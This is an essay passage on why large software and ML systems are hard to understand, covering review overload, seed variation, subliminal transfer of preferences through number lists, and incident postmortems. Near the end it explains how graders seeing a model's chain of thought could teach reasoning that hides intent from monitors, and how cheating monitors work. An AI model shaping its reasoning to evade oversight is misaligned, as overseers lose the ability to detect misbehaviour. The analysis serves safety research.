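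A team's understanding of its system can also go out of date even when the team hasn't changed its code or instructions. Interviewees said that an agent may plan or use its tools differently after a provider updates the language model behind it. The shop had a similar problem when its supplier started marking missing ages with 999, but in that case a programmer could look at the new records and see what had changed.

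These accounts are good evidence that some experienced people have lost track of their own code, but weaker evidence of how much anyone understands. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, and all of them built the kind of product they described, which might make them too optimistic. People are also unreliable judges of gaps in their own knowledge. In Oertel's experiment, 18 of 33 participants rated their understanding of generated and self-written code equally, though as a group they performed worse on the generated code. To check such reports in a large system, a researcher would have to ask its developers questions with known answers, or time them as they diagnose real faults.

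Interviews have also found problems outside the code. Sambasivan and colleagues described in 2021 how data problems in AI projects can build up unnoticed. In the more recent interviews by Lyu and colleagues, 18 of the 20 participants reported having no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Teams sometimes judged agents with old tests simply because the tests already existed, even though they could reject a valid or better solution. One participant said that public benchmarks could become useless as a reference within about three months because developers deliberately optimised for them. Developers can therefore be unsure what a project's test scores still measure.

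### Why software mostly works anyway

If developers understand so little of large systems, it is surprising that these systems work as well as they do. For *Four presumed gaps in the software engineering research community's knowledge*, Prechelt (2019) questioned 54 people, nearly all senior researchers, around a major software conference in 2018. He gave them a card stating that software is complex, that most of it works only approximately well, and that most software engineers have modest abilities, and then asked what keeps the world of software from breaking down.

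They most often credited the developers, which fits Naur's view, but Prechelt also listed 13 other factors, including testing, constant repairs, division into modules, and users who find ways around faults. Two researchers rejected the statement that software is complex. They said that only a tiny part of a program's possible states matters in practice, so developers don't have to reason about all of them. This is close to the mathematical point that a program with 2^100 paths can be easy to check if its conditions don't interact. Their argument would also explain how a team can keep a system running with a very incomplete theory of it.

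Prechelt was more interested in what the researchers left out. Those who agreed that software is complex neither defined complexity nor gave evidence for the claim, and across all the interviews people referred to specific research only 11 times. He concluded that the field does not understand complexity well and does not yet base its views on evidence. This seems a bit harsh, since half of the interviews lasted between four and ten minutes and most people had no time to prepare. He admits that they might have given better evidence after a few days' thought. Still, their answers are best read as informed opinions about why software survives. One researcher worried that more automation would remove the people who now step in at the last minute when software misbehaves.

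### When code arrives faster than people can review it

Developers learn about each other's code partly by reviewing it. They usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can comment on and approve before the changes are merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

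The company roughly reached this goal. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

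Together, these figures suggest that for every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were later about 310, and that the number no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. Reviewers couldn't keep up, even though the number of pull requests with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 to 61 lines.

The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures count only problems that somebody noticed and don't measure how well anyone knows the code. If automated reviewers catch as many mistakes as people did, quality can hold steady for years while fewer and fewer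 people have read the program. Ginac predicts that the number of defects will stay the same but each new kind of failure will take longer to diagnose. The company's data can't test this prediction because they don't include how long developers spent on diagnosis.

In the same study, developers' output after they started using AI rose by about 44 per cent in projects the company had created since 2022 and by about 12 per cent in older ones. The second increase was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two was. Older projects may contain more of the unwritten knowledge that agents can't retrieve. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

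Some organisations no longer try to have people read all their code. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They therefore want independent auditors to ask the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain, without AI help, how it works. Such audits would also produce the evidence missing here, since they would test how well people understand a large system they work on.

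An extreme case is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. In July 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, reported porting 535,496 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. To read every line in that time, an engineer working eight hours a day would have had to read about 100 lines a minute. At a more realistic 12 lines a minute, it would take 93 eight-hour days.

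A port is a fairly favourable case because the original program still exists. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. If the new version keeps the old structure, much of what they knew about the original still applies. Where the structure changed, they are in the same position as Ginac's payment engineer, except that all the changes came in less than two weeks.

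If agents wrote a program of the same size from scratch, there would be no older version to compare it with, and nobody would have a theory of it from earlier work. It could be opaque on its first day, with almost no history, because of its size and the way its parts interact. Its owners could keep a record of every instruction and change, which most old programs don't have. But they would have to be careful with any reasons the agents gave. A practitioner in Tavantzis's review warns that an AI may "invent a confident-sounding reason, which is worse than admitting it doesn't know".

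## Training experiments: how a model's history shapes its behaviour

It is hard to say how much of a climate model's opacity comes from its history and how much from its size, because nobody can rerun the 15 years in which it grew. A neural network's history is easier to vary. Researchers can keep the code and network size the same, retrain the network from different starting weights or on the same data in a different order, and compare the results.

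For some models, outsiders can do this too. The developers of Pythia, a family of language models, published the code, settings and training data, along with 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each model. A programmer can read the code, and anyone can read a single training document, but nobody can read all the training data. It contains about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take one person roughly 7,500 years to read at 250 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year.

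The pipeline therefore has opacity of scale and history, while the weights it produces through training have opacity of parts. The Pythia model with 160 million weights was updated 143,000 times during training, so a complete log would list about 23 trillion changes to individual weights, each a simple subtraction.

### One update

Suppose the shop wants to predict how much a group will spend from the number of people in it and the number of coats they hang up. It uses a model with two weights, a and b:

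```
prediction = a × people + b × coats
new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient
```

The gradient for a weight measures how fast the error would grow if that weight alone increased. The learning rate is a small number that the programmer chooses, here 0.1. The training data come from January, when every customer has a coat and spends £10. The program starts with random weights, say a = 1 and b = 3, so it predicts £4 for the first customer. If the error is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual spending, the gradient for each weight is 2 × (4 − 10) × 1 = −12. The program multiplies this gradient by the learning rate to get −1.2 and subtracts the result from each weight, so the weights rise to 2.2 and 4.2.

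The prediction is now £6.40, and the second update adds only 0.72 to each weight. If b had still been 3, that update would have added 0.96 to a. So the change to one weight depends on the current value of the other, which depends on every earlier change to both.

The updates bring the weights closer and closer to a = 4 and b = 6. If the program had started with a = 7 and b = 1, they would have approached 8 and 2 instead. Both models are right about every customer in January. In July, when a customer comes in without a coat, the first model predicts £4 and the second £8. They differ only because of their random starting weights, which the program has since overwritten.

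The order of the data can also matter. Suppose a and b add up to 10, and the next two customers spend £5 and then £15. The sum is 10.8 after both updates, but it would be 9.2 if the £15 customer came first. In a network with several layers, weights multiply each other's effects, so a small early difference can grow.

### Learning opacity

Learning opacity is the lack of understanding of how a network's weights develop during training. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl stress that it remains even when researchers have full access to the training process. Someone who has the code, the settings and the data has a complete and accurate description of that process, whereas meteorologists have no such description of the weather. But researchers lack what Stein and Raidl, following Lenhard, call pragmatic understanding. They can't foresee even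 roughly what a change will do without working it out, so they find it hard to steer the process.

The first source of learning opacity that Stein and Raidl identify is sensitivity to the starting weights. Kaiming He and co-authors found in 2015 that a network could learn with one strategy for drawing these weights at random and fail to learn with another, even though two such strategies may differ only in how widely they spread the numbers. This evidence is about the choice of strategy, and Stein and Raidl think the particular numbers drawn matter less.

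The second source is feedback, as in the coat example. Stein and Raidl suggest that feedback may be why nobody has found a usable theory of how the weights of a realistic network develop. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of statistical inference.

The third source is sensitivity to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017) changed a single training image too slightly for a person to see, and this reversed a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

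Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity "may be irreducible", because networks without these three properties would learn in a fundamentally different way. Their argument is convincing for the data, since a network that did not respond to its data would learn nothing. It is less convincing for the starting weights, because nobody wants a model's behaviour to depend on random numbers, and a developer who has read He's results can choose the strategy that works. Always starting from the same numbers would make the outcome repeatable, but wouldn't help anyone predict what other numbers would produce.

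They also say that learning opacity isn't a matter of cognitive limitation, which is doubtful. Foreseeing a result without exact calculation is useful mainly to people who can't do the calculation. Laplace's demon, which could do it, would have little use for such foresight. In Humphreys's terms, learning opacity looks like ordinary essential opacity.

Very simple processes can also be this hard to predict. Stein and Raidl describe a rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by one minus itself and then by 4. After ten repetitions, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. Researchers can measure how closely a training run resembles this process.

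### Same code, different seeds

A random seed is a number from which a program derives its random choices, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, changing only the seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

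They call a pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The shop's January model is an example. Testing it on any number of randomly chosen January customers would not show whether it predicts £4 or £8 for a customer without a coat.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in more practical systems. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina differed more on pictures from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. They also trained five copies of the language model BERT on general text (pretraining), then trained each one 20 times to decide whom a pronoun refers to (fine-tuning). All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent, but the correlation between their gendered choices and the actual share of women in each profession ranged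 from 0.26 to 0.51.

Models from the same pretraining run tended to be similar in this respect. A random choice at the start of pretraining had effects that later fine-tuning didn't remove, a little like the entrenched features of climate models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to study such effects in the cognitive biases of language models. The researchers repeat the fine-tuning with three random seeds and keep everything else constant, so a bias that appears every time is unlikely to be due to chance in the fine-tuning.

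More recent experiments suggest that much of a training run is quite predictable. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied 50 pretraining runs of small Pythia models, ten for each of five sizes. Average accuracy was consistent across seeds, with only two clear outliers among the 50 runs. Models of all sizes began to answer better than chance after about 1,000 updates. Someone who has watched a few of these runs can roughly predict how the next one will go, which is a fair amount of pragmatic understanding.

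The models' answers to individual questions were less predictable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models trained with different random seeds, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), and the models ended up at about 0.5. If each question had four equally popular answers, two models would agree on about 62 per cent of questions. People can know a good deal about what a pipeline usually produces and still be unable to say how a particular model will answer a particular question.

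*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the effects of starting weights and data order by training three groups of five models. The standard deviation of the final error was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Either source of randomness alone seems to produce almost the whole spread. If the two had independent effects that added up, varying both should have given about 0.0105. But with only five models in each group, these estimates could easily be off by a third, so the experiment doesn't rule out independent, additive effects.

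The choice of seed can also affect safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, using a different seed each time. Fine-tuning always made the models more harmful, but in the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in how the model generates its answers.

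A developer who compares one run of an old recipe with one run of a new one may therefore be measuring random variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) made such comparisons, then repeated a single recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote.

Experiments that vary the seed also depend on the code that uses it. In the pipeline for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed reached the code that sets the starting weights but not the code that shuffles the data. All three seeds in each comparison therefore used the same data in the same order, so the reported spread did not include the effect of order. As in the shop's program, each part worked correctly on its own, and adding one line of code would fix the problem.

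A similar fault affected a set of PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the developers had not used different seeds for these weights, and had to train replacements. This set is separate from the 50 runs that vary both the starting weights and the data order.

### Numbers that carry a preference

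Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, so one model's history can become part of another's. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that seem unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

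Cloud and co-authors attributed this to shared starting weights. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on anything the teacher produces moves it toward the teacher. They found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights.

For example, two copies of the shop's model might both start with a = 4 and b = 6. One of them, the teacher, gets a single update on a customer without a coat who spends £9. Its a rises to 5, and b stays the same because there is no coat. It now predicts £11 for every customer with a coat. If the other copy, the student, trains on these predictions until it matches them, its weights become 4.5 and 6.5. Its prediction for a customer without a coat rises from £4 to £4.50, halfway to the teacher's £5, although it has never been trained on such a customer. A student that started with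 a = 8 and b = 2 would raise the same prediction from £8 to £8.50, further from the teacher's.

Tang and colleagues tested whether real models need shared starting weights for a preference to pass from teacher to student. They used Pythia models and a version of OLMo, another family with published data and code. They compared students trained on numbers from a teacher with an animal preference to control students trained on numbers from a model without one. The table gives the share of students whose preference was stronger than every control's, and how much stronger it typically was in those students than in matched controls. The share would rarely exceed 5 per cent by chance.

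| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require shared starting weights, but it is far stronger when the models share a history. The experiments mostly used small models and harmless preferences. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students became worse at ordinary language.

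Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied students trained with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The effect appeared only for some sizes of this added set and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions at the top of the prompt. One group of students, trained with the standard instructions for the model Qwen, named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when given those instructions, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

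Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia after training all the weights, so LoRA isn't necessary in every model, and the title of Nief's paper is overstated. But both groups found that the strength of the effect varies a lot with the details of training, and a developer would find it hard to predict which preferences will transfer.

Someone inspecting the training data could easily read each list of numbers but would find nothing about cats. Tang and colleagues found that part of the signal lies in how often each number occurs. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same rates, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference, and OLMo students 5 to 36 per cent. An inspector could count the numbers and notice unusual rates, but would have no obvious way to connect them with an animal.

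Testing the teacher isn't enough either. In a second set of experiments, teachers learned to prefer bears from documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. Teachers whose documents mentioned it at the start scored nearly the same on preference for bears as those whose documents mentioned it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference to their students. The known difference between the two groups was in their training documents.

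### What a fully published pipeline makes possible

Published pipelines help outsiders find mistakes. Tang and colleagues could check the starting weights of the PolyPythias models because the early checkpoints were public. Checkpoints also show when a behaviour appears. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models began to favour male words between the 100th and the 1,000th update, at about the time they learned grammatical gender. Outsiders studying a closed model have to rely on the developer for such information.

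One of Ratti's conditions for scientists to have control over a method is that they can trace how it works in terms their field accepts. Control in this sense comes in degrees. With a published pipeline, researchers can trace how the data was collected, when the learning rate changed and which document the model processed at which step, but they still can't tell from it what a particular weight is for.

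People often want to trace a language model's answer back to its training data. Suppose a model says that a particular shop opens at nine. If the training data are public, a researcher can search them for that sentence. Finding it shows that the model could have learned the answer there, but not that it did. The model might have learned the opening time from a different page or inferred it from other shops' hours.

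A search that finds nothing can be just as valuable, because it can show that a test question wasn't in the training data word for word and so the model can't simply have memorised it. The data could still have influenced the answer, though. For example, a search for "cat" in a file of three-digit numbers would find nothing, even if training on those numbers changed what a model says about cats.

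To find out whether a document caused an answer, researchers would have to remove it and train the model again. If 50 pages containing the same sentence together caused the answer, removing one will probably change nothing. If the answer does change, the difference may be due to chance, since removing a document can also change the order of the rest.

Repeated runs can separate the effect of the data from random variation between runs, but many may be needed. If the standard deviation is about 0.008, as in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, and removing some of the data changes the average error by 0.004, researchers need 2 × (2 × 0.008 / 0.004)² = 32 runs with the data and another 32 without for the difference to be twice its standard error. That may be affordable for a small model, but van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because larger models would have cost too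 much to train repeatedly.

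## Failure reports: faults that arose from readable parts

Researchers can retrain a small model dozens of times to find out what made a difference, but when a large system fails in use, its owners have only one failure to study, along with some logs and the memories of the people who built it. A few owners and one regulator have published detailed accounts of such failures. In most of these cases, a programmer could have read every line that contributed to the fault.

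### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated and set out the causes in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

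The fault was in a router, a program that received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and filled each one by sending "child" orders to the exchanges. One of the router's features, Power Peg, originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have sent child orders indefinitely if switched on.

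A flag, a setting that is either yes or no, had been the switch for Power Peg. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors and reused this flag to switch on the new code. It meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. But a technician who was installing the new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The same flag now had different effects on different machines:

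```
until 2003:            flag = yes  →  Power Peg runs and stops when the order is full
2012, seven servers:   flag = yes  →  the new code runs
2012, eighth server:   flag = yes  →  Power Peg runs and doesn't stop
```

The exchange's programme began on 1 August, and the eighth server received 212 orders with the flag set. These led to 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 19,000 per order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this to the router.

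Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but they undid only half of it. The incoming orders still had the flag set to yes, so those servers began to run Power Peg too.

| Step | Main source of the trouble |
|---|---|
| Knight leaves Power Peg on its servers after 2003 | History |
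| Programmers move the count in 2005 and don't retest Power Peg | History and interaction |
| Programmers reuse the old flag in 2012 | History and interaction |
| A technician misses one of eight servers | An ordinary slip, with scale as a minor factor |
| Staff can't quickly tell where the unwanted shares come from | Scale |
| Staff remove the new code and activate Power Peg on more servers | Interaction |

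Scale did little to cause the failure, since there were only eight servers. The SEC thought a simple double-check could have caught the missed server. Comparing the files on the eight machines would have been enough, even for someone who didn't know what Power Peg was. This fits Newman's view that such opacity comes mostly from bad engineering.

But the code's history made the slip far more expensive. Knight's eighth server ran a feature that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier and had since accidentally broken. When a technician misses a server during an ordinary update, it usually keeps running last week's code, and some customers wait for a new feature.

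Scale mattered more once the trading had started. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly work out what had produced them. Knight had received a warning of sorts ten months earlier, when a trading desk accidentally used test data for real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

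### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and other Google engineers, mentions Knight Capital's loss as a warning about leaving old experimental code in place. The paper notes that the learning code is only a small part of a working machine-learning system, and that the rest can accumulate technical debt like any other software. It also describes a problem that comes from the learning itself, summed up as "changing anything changes everything".

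The shop's model of customer spending illustrates this. Training on January's customers, who each spent £10, raised its weights for people and coats from 1 and 3 to 4 and 6. Suppose a programmer adds a third input, the number of hats, with a starting weight of 0, and every customer in January also had a hat. The three weights start with a sum of 4 and have to reach 10. Each rises by 2, so they end at 3, 5 and 2.

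The weights for people and coats are different, although nothing about people or coats has changed, and the prediction for a July customer with neither a coat nor a hat has fallen from £4 to £3. In an ordinary program, the programmer could have written a separate routine for hats and left the others alone, but the model's weights all have to fit the same data together.

So a developer who changes one input, setting or set of training examples can't assume the rest of the model will behave as before. The code around a model can also cause faults, even when the weights don't change.

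### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the software and machines that run the models.

One fault was in the routing of requests. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could take in up to a million tokens. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how requests were shared among the servers, which happened to send more of them to the wrong machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

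Another fault began on 25 August, when engineers installed a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so a Thai word might appear in the middle of an English answer. This seems to have been an ordinary mistake with no long history behind it.

The remaining fault began with a repair. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the options, and they added a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different levels of precision. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose one part calculates the highest probability as 0.414, while another keeps only two decimal places and stores it as 0.41. If the program then discards every token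 below 0.414, it discards the most probable one. Each part does its own arithmetic correctly, as in the shop's program.

In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding another fault, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on factors such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

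This is a harder case than the shop's forgotten line about groups of seven, which someone could have explained in a note. Anthropic's engineers knew why the workaround was there, but it also had an unintended effect, which even a perfect record of past decisions would not have included.

### Why the overlap delayed diagnosis

Engineers often look for a cause by asking what the bad cases have in common, but this works badly when there are several causes. The three faults affected different models and machines, at different rates and with different symptoms. Anthropic describes the result as looking like "random, inconsistent degradation".

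Overlap can also make a correct repair look useless. Suppose three faults spoil 8, 2 and 1 per cent of answers, with no answer affected by more than one fault. If engineers remove the second fault, the share of spoiled answers falls only from 11 to 9 per cent, and users keep complaining. The engineers may conclude that they were wrong about the cause.

Anthropic's usual tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults were also small at first. If a model normally gets 80 per cent of 1,000 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the score by only 0.64 points, even if it made every affected answer wrong. A fault that affects 16 per cent could lower it by up to 12.8 points, which would be easy to see, but only if the test questions went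 through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run such tests continuously on the systems its users rely on.

Privacy rules slowed the engineers down too, because they limited access to the conversations in which things had gone wrong.

These faults were in ordinary code, but they were probably harder to notice because the weights are opaque. As with a climate model, nobody knows exactly what the output would have been without the fault, so a somewhat worse answer looks much like an ordinary one. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user reports.

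### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, again attributed the problems to three separate changes, only one of which was a programming mistake.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning because some users waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted. Users disliked the change, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. Anthropic knew about the loss of quality beforehand, so this is hardly a case of opacity, although the change must have made the other complaints harder to interpret.

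The programming mistake took effect on 26 March. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to save computation. Instead, it kept deleting older reasoning at every later turn. Claude continued to work, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

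This change had passed human and automated review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault occurred only in sessions that had been left idle, and it involved the part of Claude Code that manages the conversation, the interface to the model, and the model's reasoning feature. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

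Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the mistake when it had all the relevant repositories, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is weak evidence, since it concerns one already known fault, but it fits the idea that a reviewer of such code needs to see enough of the other parts. Anthropic decided to give its automated reviewer more of the surrounding code.

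The last change, on 16 April, was a plain-English instruction. Anthropic told the model to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers then ran a wider range of tests, removing lines from the instructions to see what each line did. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

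People can understand that instruction without knowing how to program, but its effect on code quality was hard to foresee because it depended on the model's weights. Anthropic says the instruction lowered code quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, which is very much what Sculley and co-authors warned about.

In both episodes, changes on different timetables affected different groups of users, and the combined effect looked like a general decline that tests at first failed to reproduce. After the 2025 episode, Anthropic had developed more sensitive tests for telling working implementations of a model from broken ones, but the next faults were in the product built around the model. In 2026 it could at least immediately rule out the software that runs the models, where all three of the earlier faults had been.

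### Graders that could see a model's reasoning

Faults can also enter a model through its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt (called an episode), and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers can read the CoT for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If graders also have access to it, a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that reveals what it is doing, so some developers try to withhold the CoT from graders.

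In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its description of the model Opus 4.5, saying it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. A few months later, in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the scoring code in about 8 per cent of reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The error had also affected the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

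OpenAI disclosed a similar fault in 2026. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed it with OpenAI's staff before publication. According to Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI used an affected grader in 1.5 per cent of the episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Anthropic's checks for cheating could work well and still miss a grader that had access to the model's reasoning. Before training, Anthropic examined the tasks for ways to score well by cheating and for instructions that didn't match the scoring. During training, it monitored the episodes, using monitoring that caught about 90 per cent of known examples of cheating in a test. But a grader with access to the reasoning may still give sensible scores, and the model may do nothing unusual.

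Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* offers an explanation of how the error arose, which it describes as wild speculation. It suggests that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could have made the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for making sure that none of them did. If so, two routines like these, which are invented, would have been enough:

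```
record(episode):  give everything the model wrote
score(episode):   ask the grader to mark record(episode)
```

The first routine is what a programmer needs to find out why an episode went wrong. The second works if the record contains only the answer. As with the shop's -1, the problem is an assumption that isn't written in either routine.

OpenAI found its fault by building a program to detect this kind of exposure and running it on past training runs. By then, it had already released models trained with the fault. Anthropic noticed a much smaller fault first. Redwood Research reports that this earlier, separate error exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Noticing it evidently did not lead Anthropic to find the larger fault in time to protect Mythos Preview.

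Later Anthropic models had the problem as well. Anthropic estimated that it affected at least 2.7 per cent of episodes for two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a news summary from the brokerage Webull. The summary also describes a different error that Anthropic caught during training, in which a fault in the data taught Mythos 5 some undesirable behaviours it was only supposed to learn to flag.

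### What a hundred checks would have found

Redwood Research thinks that somebody who looked at exactly what the graders had received in 100 random cases would probably have noticed the 8 per cent fault. The sum is similar to the one behind the 3/n bound. If a share f of episodes is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen episodes include at least one faulty one is:

```
1 − (1 − f)^n
for f = 0.08 and n = 100:    1 − 0.92^100   = about 0.9998
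for f = 0.0001 and n = 100:  1 − 0.9999^100 = about 0.01
```

So 100 checks would include a case of the larger fault with a probability above 99.9 per cent, but would include a case of the smaller one only about 1 per cent of the time. The shares that the two companies reported give these results:

| Share of faulty episodes | Chance that 100 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
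| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

These figures hold only if the person checking recognises the fault. Someone who opened a grader's input and found a task, some reasoning and an answer might well think nothing was wrong. Redwood Research therefore adds the condition that the checker must know graders aren't supposed to see the reasoning. It also notes that a representative sample may not be available before the first full training run.

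The chance of finding a fault also depends on where the checker looks. If the faulty episodes, 0.01 per cent of the total, all fell within the last hundredth of training, they would make up 1 per cent of the episodes there, and 100 random checks of that part would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. The same number of checks spread at random over the whole run would have little chance of finding one, even if the faults were concentrated where they could do more damage.

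Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger fault in the earlier models should have taken only a few person-hours. Outsiders can't be sure of this, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. If so, the fault lasted through several models because nobody looked in the right place, not because it was hard to understand. In Humphreys's terms, the training process was opaque to its developers during that time, but not essentially opaque, at least in this respect.

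### Causes that look obvious afterwards

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on the morning of Knight's failure, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and the firm had not used Power Peg for nine years. The emails look like an obvious warning to anyone who has read the SEC's order. But a report written after the cause is known naturally includes the clues that pointed to it and leaves out most of the other messages staff were ignoring that morning, nearly all of which may have been harmless.

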